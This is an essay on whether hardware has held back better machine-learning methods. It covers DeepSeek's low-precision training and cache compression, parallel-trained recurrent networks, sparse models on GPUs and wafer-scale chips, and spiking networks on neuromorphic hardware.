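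**8-bit training.** The H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers take up half the memory. But the usual 8-bit format has only three bits for the fraction, so rounding can change a number by up to 6%. The numbers in a matrix also share a scale factor, so one very large value can force the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek's developers gave a separate scale factor to each group of 128 numbers in the data and to each 128 by 128 block of parameters. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, this lost less than 0.25% accuracy relative to BF16, a 16-bit format.

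Even this carefully fitted model did not suit the chip perfectly. Moving data between chips occupied up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units during training. The run reached about 44% of the H800's peak BF16 speed, even though most of its matrix multiplications used the faster 8-bit format.

### The 2026 models

DeepSeek continued in the same direction with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 49 billion. Its attention layers also shrink the cache by combining tokens into shared entries. Some layers combine small groups of tokens and read only the most relevant entries, while others combine much larger groups and read every entry. With a million tokens of text, the model needs a tenth of the cache and 27% of the operations per new token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

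The developers also removed the limit on how many servers a token can reach. They kept training efficient by reorganising how the chips divide the work, and wrote a kernel that computes with one group of experts while data for the next is in transit. The kernel ran typical inference work 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, and they tested it on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Better software was enough to lift a restriction that bad links had imposed on the model.

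The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token. Only four of its 40 layers create long-range cache entries, and most of the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for each token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes because the model stores each number in about four bits.

| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache for 100,000 tokens (gigabytes) |
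|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,096 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327,680 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.09 |

The last two rows leave out a small store for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the text. From V3 to V4.1-Flash, the cache shrank 79-fold in under two years, mostly through changes to the model. The models kept improving as the cache shrank. V4.1-Flash solves 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash, though V4.1-Flash is also larger and has better training data.

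Someone who believes in an overhang could also cite this record, since it shows how much improvement was possible on existing chips. But the savings came in several steps, each of which built on a working product, and a smaller cache mainly reduces the resources needed to process long texts.

### What developers request and what chip makers supply

Zhao and colleagues end most parts of their paper with requests to chip makers. They want matrix units that add up 8-bit products more precisely, because the H800's keep only 13 bits of the fraction. They want those units to apply the scale factors for small groups of numbers directly, which would avoid moving partial results to slower parts of the chip. They also ask for a separate processor to handle network traffic, and for one system that joins the links within and between servers.

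NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already meet the request about scale factors. NVIDIA announced them in March 2024, nine months before DeepSeek released V3, so it was not responding to DeepSeek. Both companies had run into the same problem with coarse number formats and solved it in similar ways.

By 2026, DeepSeek's requests had changed. *DeepSeek-V4* advises chip makers not to increase link speeds without limit, since one gigabyte a second for every 6.1 teraFLOPS of arithmetic is enough for its largest model. The developers now want quicker signalling between GPUs. They also want more electrical power in reserve, because their kernel keeps arithmetic, memory and network busy at once. On the algorithm side, they propose a simpler activation function that needs no exponentials or division. If a chip takes two to three years to design, as Hooker reports, a manufacturer that had started work on the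 2025 list would deliver the chip after its customers' priorities had changed. Chip makers do adapt to algorithms, but slowly, so this works best for needs that last.

Low-precision arithmetic has been one such need. Ordinary scientific computing uses 32 or 64 bits per number. Google designed BF16 for neural networks, which tolerate coarse rounding but need a wide range of magnitudes, so the format keeps the range of a 32-bit number and drops most of the fraction. NVIDIA added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2022 and 4-bit with Blackwell. Model developers sometimes take years to adopt a format that chips already support. According to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model had used 8-bit floating-point training before V3. At other times, developers adopt a format before chips can take full advantage of it. V4 stores its experts in four bits, which saves memory, but multiplying those numbers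 by 8-bit data is no faster than before on existing hardware. The developers calculate that future chips could make this multiplication a third more efficient.

Sparsity led to a compromise in which hardware came to support a restricted form of it and developers adapted their networks to fit. Researchers had found that they could remove most of the parameters from many trained networks, but this left unstructured sparsity, which matrix units can't exploit. In 2020, NVIDIA released the A100, which has twice its normal peak speed for matrices with 2:4 sparsity, where two of every four neighbouring numbers must be zero. To use this feature, developers typically remove the two smallest parameters in each group of four and then retrain the network to recover accuracy. The largest language models now get most of their sparsity from mixtures of experts instead.

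### Whether mutual adaptation is itself a lottery

The strongest objection is that adaptation can get stuck. Suppose chips and algorithms deliver the following amounts of useful work per dollar (the numbers are invented):

| | Today's chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Today's algorithm | 1 | 0.7 |
| New algorithm | 0.5 | 10 |

The new algorithm and chip together are ten times better than the current pair, but a researcher who changes only the algorithm loses half the value, and a chip maker who changes only the chip loses 30%. If each side makes only changes that bring an immediate improvement, both stay with the current pair, which is a local optimum. Every further refinement of that pair makes leaving it less attractive. On this view, DeepSeek's success is an example of the hardware lottery, because the company applied its ingenuity to the kind of model that already runs well on GPUs.

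DeepSeek's papers contain two small examples of developers passing over a more accurate number format because of hardware. Zhao and colleagues tested a format called LogFMT, which spaces its values evenly on a logarithmic scale fitted to each group of 128 numbers. On models of about 7 billion parameters, training with 8-bit LogFMT was more accurate than with either standard 8-bit format. They dropped it because GPUs compute logarithms and exponentials too slowly, and converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100% overhead to sending them. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the developers kept a standard 4-bit format for one part of the attention mechanism so that the model would run on as many chips as possible, although other formats were more accurate.

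One reply is that hardware and algorithms don't always develop separately. Google designs both chips and models, so it can change them together if it expects the combination to be worthwhile. Developers can also work around a feature that chips lack. The main cache of V4.1-Flash uses a more accurate 4-bit format that the chips needn't support, because the program converts the numbers back before using them. An idea that fails in its original form may also succeed in another. Sparsity succeeded in the form of mixtures of experts, and researchers have since redesigned recurrent networks to train in parallel.

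Saphra and colleagues add that researchers can shape hardware by writing algorithms and software for new kinds of chip before they are common, which helps create a market for them. But they note that the dominant approach influences which tools people build. Machine translation supports both points. A method refined over ten years lost its lead within two, so the lock-in was not permanent. But the GPUs that made this possible came from the video game industry, and translation researchers could not have counted on that.

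These replies make a very large missed opportunity less likely but don't rule it out. LogFMT was a modest loss that chip makers could fix with a small circuit. A sudden jump would require an alternative that is far better than current methods but has no useful form on existing chips, so nobody benefits from moving partway towards it. DeepSeek's record can't show how many such alternatives exist, because a company that must ship a model every year or so has little reason to look for them.

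## How recurrent networks perform once they can be trained in parallel

Recurrent networks offer the nearest thing to a controlled test of whether poorly suited hardware can hide a better method. They were the dominant design for text until about 2018, and *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, named step-by-step processing as their main flaw. The Stanford dissertation *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes them as losers of the hardware lottery. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train them in parallel on ordinary GPUs. Recurrent networks should now outperform transformers if hardware was the obstacle, and stay behind if they lost on merit.

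The test is imperfect, because researchers had to change the networks to make them affordable to train this way.

### Solving all the steps at once

A recurrent network computes its state at each token from the previous state and the current input:

h_l = f(h_{l−1}, x_l), for l = 1, …, L

The obvious program applies f to a text of L tokens L times in a row. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, work done at Apple, instead treat the L states as unknowns in one system of equations:

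h₁ − f(0, x₁) = 0
h₂ − f(h₁, x₂) = 0
…
h_L − f(h_{L−1}, x_L) = 0

The program solves the system as follows:

1. Guess every state. The first guess is f(0, x_l), the value each state would have if the one before it were zero.
2. Replace f by a straight line that matches its value and slope at the current guess, as in Newton's method. Each new state is then a linear function of the new state before it, h_l = a_l h_{l−1} + b_l, with known a_l and b_l.
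3. Solve these linear steps with a parallel scan.
4. Use the result as the next guess, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the states stop changing.

The scan works because two linear steps in a row make one linear step:

h_l = a_l a_{l−1} h_{l−2} + (a_l b_{l−1} + b_l)

In the first round, the program merges every step with the one before it, all at the same time, so each merged step spans two tokens. In the next round, it merges these into steps that span four. After about log₂ L rounds, the program has every state.

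For a small example, let f(h, x) = x + h²/4, with an input of 1 at each of four tokens. The slope of f is h/2. The first guess is 1 for every state, so the slope is 0.5 and the linear version of the last three steps is h_l = 0.5h_{l−1} + 0.75. The first scan round gives the second state, 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 = 1.25, and merges the later steps into h_l = 0.25h_{l−2} + 1.125. The second round gives the third state, 0.25 × 1 + 1.125 = 1.375, and the fourth, 0.25 × 1.25 + 1.125 = 1.4375. Two more iterations reach the exact answer:

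| Token | First guess | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.375 | 1.3906 | 1.3906 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4375 | 1.4834 | 1.4835 |

This is more work than the loop for four tokens, but for 2,048 tokens, the length Danieli and colleagues used in training, three iterations of an 11-round scan take 33 rounds instead of 2,048 steps.

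Newton's method always reaches the exact states within L iterations, where L is the text's length, but it would be slower than the loop if it needed that many. In the experiments, three iterations were enough for both untrained and trained networks. Gonzalez proves that the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of L if the network is stable, meaning that a small disturbance to the state dies away, and that the method needs too many iterations to be useful if the network is chaotic, meaning that small disturbances grow. Some recurrent networks therefore remain slow on GPUs, and the test does not cover them.

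A researcher developed the parallel scan in 1973 with an early parallel computer, the ILLIAC IV, in mind. By Gonzalez's account, the method's other ingredients had all existed for at least 30 years when two groups combined them in 2023. He suggests that the knowledge was scattered across fields, and that Newton iterations were impractical until GPUs had thousands of processors and gigabytes of memory. So someone had to discover the algorithm, but it would have been much less useful on earlier hardware.

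### What had to change in the networks

The state and slope in the example are single numbers, but in a real network the state is a vector of d numbers and the slope is a d by d matrix, which shows how each number in one state affects each number in the next. The 7-billion-parameter models in *ParaRNN* divide each layer's state into four parts of 1,024 numbers. For one text of 2,048 tokens, the full matrices for a single layer would fill about 17 gigabytes in BF16, and each merge in the scan would take about two billion operations per part.

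Danieli and colleagues avoided this by simplifying two classic designs, the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). In their versions, ParaLSTM and ParaGRU, the recurrent matrices are diagonal, so each number in the state depends on the input and its own past, but not on the other numbers in the previous state. This reduces the number of slopes per token from a million to about a thousand for the GRU and a few thousand for the LSTM. Ordinary layers after each recurrent layer then mix the numbers.

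The architecture around the recurrent cells is also new. The cells replace attention in a modern transformer, and the layers include a short convolution and a form of normalisation borrowed from Mamba, a recent recurrent design. The network keeps the gates of the GRU and of a later LSTM variant but otherwise differs from both.

### Speed and accuracy after the change

The parallel method ran the recurrent cells up to 665 times as fast as a simple loop. This figure exaggerates how much hardware had held recurrent networks back, because earlier researchers wrote sequential code that was faster than a simple loop and processed many texts together. The speed also depended on careful programming. On texts of 512 tokens, ParaLSTM ran at about half of Mamba's speed when only the scan used a custom GPU kernel, and at about 1.5 times Mamba's speed when a single kernel ran the whole Newton procedure.

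The most important comparison for complete models is with transformers. The next table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 9 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among nine equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The last column gives the time per training step relative to the transformer's.

| Model | 400M parameters | 1B | 2.9B | 7B | Time per step at 2.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
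| Transformer | 17.00 | 12.90 | 10.97 | 9.55 | 1.00 |
| ParaLSTM | 18.40 | 13.11 | 10.87 | 9.16 | 1.50 |
| ParaGRU | 18.56 | 13.20 | 10.92 | 9.19 | 1.22 |
| Mamba2 | 16.49 | 12.26 | 10.13 | 8.62 | 1.47 |

The two revived networks, ParaGRU and ParaLSTM, start behind the transformer and end slightly ahead. At the largest size, ParaGRU still takes 18% longer to train than the transformer, and ParaLSTM 38% longer. The 7B versions roughly match the transformer on standard tests of common sense and science knowledge. All the models score near 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which is no better than guessing, so those scores can't be used to rank them.

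The recurrent networks' lead at 7 billion parameters is too small to show that they are better than the transformer. Danieli and colleagues trained each model on only 138 billion tokens, in texts of 2,048 tokens, after trying three learning rates. They also note that their networks trained more smoothly than the baselines, so the transformer may not have performed as well as it could. They claim only that classic recurrent networks can be competitive, and the results support that.

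Mamba2's results are harder to square with the idea that hardware suppressed something better. Its recurrence is linear in the state, so a single scan solves it exactly and no Newton iterations are necessary. Its designers accepted linearity in order to train in parallel. Theorists have shown that this limits what such a network can compute, and Danieli and colleagues confirmed it with networks of one layer on three artificial tasks:

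| Task | Transformer | Mamba2 | ParaGRU and ParaLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling stored pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Parity | 53% | 51% | 100% |

Mamba2 and the transformer do little better than random guessing on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Yet Mamba2 has the lowest perplexity at every size in the earlier table. The restriction that parallel chips imposed hurts performance, but not at predicting ordinary text. It might hurt performance on long tasks that require a model to keep track of a changing situation, an ability that perplexity measures poorly.

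### The classic LSTM at equal operations

Gundlach and colleagues got a very different result when they compared a small transformer with a classic LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the loss target got harder. They counted operations, not running time, so slow hardware can't explain the gap. The gap is about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2017. They attribute most of the algorithmic progress they reconstruct to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

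The researchers trained the LSTM using the best practice from before the transformer and tuned the learning rate at each size. They used a single recurrent layer because two layers did worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. But their largest model had 29 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest model in *ParaRNN*.

The *ParaRNN* results can be put on the same scale by using the transformer's perplexities at successive sizes to work out how much extra compute it needed for a given improvement. By that measure, ParaLSTM, a modernised LSTM, trails the transformer by a little less than a factor of two in compute at 400 million parameters and by about 15% at 1 billion, and has caught up by 2.9 billion. The classic LSTM, by contrast, falls further behind as compute grows.

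The two studies are compatible if most of the classic LSTM's weakness lay in the network around the recurrent cell. The classic LSTM has a single recurrent layer, while *ParaRNN* uses 24 to 32 layers, each with a large feedforward network. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from their transformer, including its modern activation function and normalisation, its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as before, so those refinements are unlikely to explain the difference in slope. The deep stack of layers is a better candidate than attention, because the *ParaRNN* models have many layers but no attention. This is an inference across two studies with different data and model sizes. Testing it would require changing the classic LSTM one part at a time.

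Hardware may still have held recurrent networks back indirectly. Training 32 recurrent layers on 138 billion tokens would have been very slow with the old sequential code, so researchers had little chance to find out which surrounding components made recurrence work at that size. If this is what happened, the hardware lottery delayed a good recurrent design by some years, though the design roughly equalled the transformer when it arrived.

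### Recurrence designed for matrix units

While some researchers were working out how to run old networks in parallel, others designed new ones that suit GPUs from the start. Most of these keep their state in a matrix S. For each token, the network computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does, and then performs

write: S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ
read: o_t = S_t q_t

This is linear attention. The state stays the same size however long the text becomes, whereas a transformer's cache grows with every token. But a matrix of fixed size eventually gets crowded. DeltaNet, a later design, first erases what the matrix already holds under the same key:

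S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where β_t sets how much to overwrite. Gated DeltaNet also lets old contents fade. Because all these updates are linear in S, a program can divide the text into chunks, process the tokens within a chunk by dense matrix multiplication, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next.

The large versions of the xLSTM, an extended LSTM, belong to this group. The original proposal had two kinds of cell, one that runs in sequence and one that trains in parallel, and the 7-billion-parameter model uses only the parallel one. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared the xLSTM with a Llama 2-type transformer in 672 training runs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. It also kept improving at the same rate when small models were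 trained on far more text than is optimal. This is the largest controlled comparison of the two designs, although its authors include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and several people who work at NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM.

In the study, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters reach nearly the same loss when compute is divided well between parameters and data. The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less compute than attention to carry information between tokens, which leaves compute for a larger model. Most of these runs use texts of 8,192 tokens. At that length, attention takes about as much compute as the rest of the transformer when the model's internal vectors have 1,024 numbers, but only about a quarter as much when they have 4,096. So the advantage should shrink as models get wider and grow as texts get longer. The comparison is also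 with full attention, which many developers have since replaced with kinds that need less compute.

*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares three text diffusion models of about 3 billion parameters, each trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The loss was 1.104 with attention, 1.134 with Mamba-2 layers and 1.102 with both, so pure recurrence was slightly worse and the mixture matched attention. But with 256,000 tokens of text, the Mamba model took 6.8 milliseconds per step and 7.5 gigabytes of memory, while the attention model took 29 milliseconds and 82 gigabytes.

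The models with recurrent layers could also find a hidden password in texts 8 to 16 times as long as their training texts, while the attention model failed at twice the length. This probably matters less in practice, because the training texts had only 1,024 tokens and developers of commercial models train on much longer ones. The memory saving applies more generally, although here too the comparison is with an uncompressed cache.

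### Nonlinear memories in 2026

Linear recurrent networks already run well on current hardware, so if hardware is still holding back a better recurrent network, that network is probably nonlinear. Two projects from 2026 show some promise.

*M²RNN* (2026) describes a recurrent network with a matrix as its state and a nonlinear update. Models that combine it with attention predicted text significantly better than equivalent combinations with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. But its steps still run in order, and its layers are so much slower than linear ones that the developers recommend using only a few in each model. They expect better kernels, or an approximation like *ParaRNN*'s, to make the layers faster. This is a case of hardware mismatch, though a small one, because the better layer is used sparingly only because it is slow.

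The other project concerns test-time training, in which the state is a small neural network. For each token, the model updates this network's weights by one step of gradient descent, so that the network learns to return the token's value when given its key. Each update depends on the weights produced by the previous one, so exact training is sequential. Earlier versions ran faster by computing a whole block of updates from the weights at the start of the block, so every update after the first was based on slightly outdated weights.

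The method in *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts by guessing the gradients for every token. Once these are fixed, the weight updates become linear, so they can run with the same kind of parallel code as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. The method then uses the result to compute better gradients, and repeats. On 4,000-token texts, two rounds of refinement matched the accuracy of the block method and ran 32 times as fast. A complete model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast. At 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the new models had lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and were about level with transformers.

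Both methods remove the sequential bottleneck by turning a nonlinear problem into a few linear ones that GPUs handle well. *Riccati State Space Models* (2026) tries to parallelise nonlinear recurrence without iterations. Neither project has reported a large advantage yet. One could still appear with scale, because the results so far come from models much smaller than commercial ones.

### What large open models use

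Some of the largest open models now use recurrence, always together with attention. These hybrids use attention in some layers because a state of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text. The other layers use recurrence, which *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains as a way to keep memory constant during generation. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that hybrids in 2026 most often use attention in about a quarter of their layers.

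The biggest example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, and 24 use attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters and mostly Mamba-2 layers. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists the layers of these and many other open models, along with the cache that each needs at two bytes per number:

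| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Cache per token (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | 27 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 0 | 78 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 40 | 3.1 |

Hybrids need less cache than Hy4, which has attention in every layer. But DeepSeek's model also has no recurrent layers, and its compressed cache is the smallest of the five models. Recurrence is one of several ways to reduce the memory needed for long texts.

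Developers have not settled on recurrent layers. Raschka's gallery has ten models with more than 500 billion parameters dated October or November 2026, and only two of them contain recurrent layers: Kimi K3.1 Pro, an update of K3, and a 560-billion-parameter hybrid. The other eight use attention throughout, usually in a form that covers only part of the text. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, adopted linear attention in MiniMax-01, according to *SpectralShift* (2026), but its October 2026 model has sparse attention in all 60 layers. According to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, one team went back to regular attention because the linear kind seemed to work on ordinary prompts but was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Kimi K3 shows that developers can overcome such problems, at least in a hybrid.

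K3 also gives a rough upper limit on how much recurrence has helped at this scale. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain comes from all the changes between the two models, including a sparser mixture of experts, new connections between layers and better data, so the recurrent layers probably account for only part of it. Kimi also reports that K3 still trailed the best closed models of the time, whose designs are not public.

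Recurrent networks that can be trained in parallel therefore match transformers on ordinary text and are more efficient on long texts, though other kinds of attention can achieve the same saving. No clearly better architecture has emerged. The nonlinear designs are the main reason to keep looking for one, and a training run at the scale of K3 with *M²RNN* or *ParaTTT* layers would be a much stronger test than any so far.

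## Whether chips built for other algorithms make those algorithms win

Researchers revived recurrent networks by changing them to suit GPUs. Engineers have also tried the reverse, building chips for methods that GPUs run badly. If hardware held these methods back, they should catch up with mainstream models once they have suitable chips. By late 2026 none had done so at large scale. The chips have been more successful than the methods, because some of them also run ordinary language models well.

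### Why skipping zeros saves little on a GPU

Unstructured sparsity is the simplest case. Suppose a layer has this small parameter matrix, in which 14 of the 20 entries, or 70%, are zero:

```
0  3  0  0  0
1  0  0  0  2
0  0  0  4  0
0  5  0  0  1
```

Suppose a matrix has 20 entries, 14 of which are zero. Multiplying it by a vector takes 20 multiplications, but only the six with nonzero entries affect the answer. A GPU's matrix unit performs all 20 anyway, because it multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once and can't skip scattered zeros.

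To skip the zeros, a program has to store the six remaining numbers together with their positions. At two bytes for each number and two for each position, the matrix takes 24 bytes instead of 40, so removing 70% of the parameters saves only 40% of the memory. With 50% zeros it saves nothing. The rows also need different amounts of work. GPU threads run in lockstep, so if each thread takes one row, the threads for the first and third rows sit idle while the other two do their second multiplication.

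The largest loss of speed comes from not using the matrix unit. A Rubin GPU's general-purpose units run at about a thirtieth of the matrix unit's speed, so doing 30% of the multiplications on them takes about nine times as long as doing all of them in the matrix unit. Skipping zeros this way saves time only when more than about 97% of the entries are zero. When memory speed limits the chip, as it does when the chip generates text for a few users, arithmetic speed matters less, and fetching fewer bytes can save time.

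### Sparse models on GPUs and on a wafer

Programmers can recover some of this loss. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that when 50% of the numbers are zero, every earlier sparse kernel was slower than the ordinary dense product on modern GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Their own kernel packs most of the nonzero numbers into the regular 2:4 pattern that the chip accelerates. About 18% of the numbers don't fit, so the kernel moves them into gaps elsewhere in the pattern and records each move in a few bits. It is faster than the dense product during text generation but slower when the model processes a long prompt, because arithmetic then limits the speed.

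Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, make activations zero instead of parameters. They train the model so that over 99% of the activations inside its feedforward layers, the intermediate results for each token, are zero. The program still has to compute one of the three matrix products in each layer in full to find out which activations are zero. If feedforward layers account for 80% of a model's operations, skipping the other two products removes about half of the total work. The measured speedup for a complete model with 2 billion parameters was about a fifth, with almost no loss of accuracy. At 0.5 billion parameters, training was slightly slower.

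The chip company Cerebras made a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), its WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer. The cores can read that memory at 21 petabytes a second, over a thousand times the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth. By the roofline formula, the WSE-3 needs only about six operations per byte to reach its listed peak of 125 petaFLOPS, compared with 208 for Rubin. That peak assumes sparse matrices. A core starts computing when a nonzero number arrives, so zeros add very little work.

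| Test | Zeros | Theoretical speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwalla and colleagues: one matrix product, Cerebras CS-3 | 70% of parameters | 3.3 | Close to theoretical |
| Lu and colleagues: one matrix product, H100 | 50% of parameters | 2 | Above 1 in generation, below 1 on long prompts |
| Cetin and colleagues: complete 2B model, H100 | 99% of feedforward activations | About 2 | 1.2 |

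The first row comes from *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024), by Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues, some of whom worked at Cerebras. It covers a single 12,000 by 12,000 matrix product, not a training run. A whole run would speed up less because it also includes attention, communication and other work that sparsity doesn't reduce. *SPDF* (2023) has a similar graph for one product on an older Cerebras machine, taken from a 2021 company talk. For inference, the 2024 paper reports speedups of up to 3 times on an ordinary CPU and 1.7 times on an A10, a cheaper GPU whose slower memory leaves more time to unpack the sparse matrix.

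They also measured how much removing parameters lowers a model's quality. They removed half the parameters of Llama-2 7B, trained it further, removed more until 70% were gone, and trained it again, using 145 billion tokens in all. Its average score fell from 42.1 to 38.7, with the largest drop on questions about world knowledge. Without the extra training, removing 70% cut the average to about 14.

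Lu and colleagues cite a perplexity of 5.95 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama with half its parameters removed, and 5.47 (lower is better) for a dense 7-billion-parameter Llama, which has roughly the same number of useful parameters. The sparse model would therefore be the worse choice even on a chip that skipped every zero with no overhead, although further training would probably narrow the gap.

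Image models show a similar pattern. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models*, Oliveira, Mocanu and Leiva (2025) trained sparse networks from scratch on ordinary GPUs. This saved no time, but it let them compare the quality of sparse and dense models. On small datasets, some sparse models matched or beat the dense one. On the much larger ImageNet, a 50% sparse model did worse than the dense one, scoring 77.4 against 64.0 on a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones (lower is better).

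Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, are more optimistic. They agree that production systems barely use sparsity, but attribute this to companies competing on accuracy before efficiency, gains that are hard to predict, and a shortage of performance engineers in the field. The 2026 kernels support the last point, since both sped up sparse models on existing chips.

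Cerebras's customers mostly want its hardware for reasons other than sparsity. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) used it to train ordinary language models of up to 13 billion parameters. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to pay more than $10 billion for Cerebras capacity to serve long answers quickly. Generating text for one user takes about one operation per byte read from memory, so it benefits from fast on-chip memory whether or not the model is sparse.

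Groq's chips also keep all their data in on-chip memory, but each holds only 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 576 of them. They generate around 300 tokens a second per user, roughly ten times as many as an H100. NVIDIA licensed the technology in December 2025 for about $20 billion, according to Patel and Singh. In both cases, unconventional hardware has made mainstream models more useful.

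### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number every time it runs. A spiking neuron outputs either a spike or nothing, as biological neurons do. It keeps an internal potential u, which leaks away over time and changes when other neurons fire:

u_t = λu_{t−1} + Σ wᵢ sᵢ,t

Here sᵢ,t is 1 if neuron i fired at step t and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the strength of the connection, and λ is the fraction of the previous step's potential that remains. When the potential u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. With λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.6, the potential goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so the neuron fires at the third step.

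Each input is either 1 (a spike) or 0, so a chip never has to multiply inputs by weights. It only adds a weight when a spike arrives. Neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the nervous system, use this by storing each neuron's weights next to the circuit that needs them and working only when there are spikes to process.

Spiking networks are harder to train than ordinary ones. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 when its potential reaches a threshold. The slope is zero on either side of the jump, so backpropagation has no signal to pass back. Researchers get around this by treating the jump as a smooth curve during training, or by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one.

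Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, provide the best test of whether spiking networks would compete if hardware were no obstacle. They trained transformers, an ordinary recurrent network called RWKV and a spiking version of RWKV on the same data, counted operations instead of time, and chose the best model size for each budget. The losses were:

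| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer | RWKV | Spiking RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 |

The extra loss from spiking falls steadily, from 0.34 to 0.23, while the gap between RWKV and the transformer stays at about 0.16. However, every loss curve flattens as compute grows, so the difference in loss can shrink even if the difference in efficiency stays constant. Measured by compute, the gap between the spiking model and the transformer shows no clear sign of closing. By interpolation from the table, the spiking model needs about 17 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 3.195 and about 14 times to reach 3.061. A larger spiking model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP reached a loss of 2.76, which again took about 17 times the compute a transformer would need.

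Neuromorphic hardware would recover part of the difference. Up to about 36% of the neurons fire at each step, so a chip that computed only when neurons spiked could skip about two thirds of the additions when running the model, and each addition needs less energy than a multiplication. But the models are small, and each non-spiking configuration was run only once. The RWKV design also dates from 2023, and later recurrent networks have closed more of the gap with transformers.

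Loihi 2, an Intel research chip with 120 cores that each have their own memory, is the most common neuromorphic platform for language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 370-million-parameter recurrent model for it. Every weight in the model's large matrices is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so additions and subtractions replace most multiplications. The researchers implemented one of the model's 24 blocks on one chip. Their preliminary estimates for the complete model are 41.5 tokens a second and 405 millijoules per token. A 500-million-parameter transformer on a small NVIDIA GPU for portable devices produced about 14 tokens a second at 785 millijoules per token.

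The transformer also scored much higher on standard tests, averaging 51.1 compared with 39.6 for the Loihi model. Most of that gap probably comes from better training, since a transformer trained like the Loihi model scored 41.1. Loihi 2's energy advantage depends on the task. When the same recurrent model reads an 8,000-token prompt, an H100 uses less energy per token than Loihi 2 (1.4 millijoules compared with 3.7) because the GPU can process many tokens together.

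Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the model to set small activations to zero. This removes about 80% of the operations on Loihi 2 and lowers the average test score from 41.9 to 39.7. Extrapolating from the earlier figures for the dense model, they project up to 37 times the throughput of a comparable transformer on the small GPU when reading a 500-token prompt. For an 8,000-token prompt, their numbers imply a factor of six.

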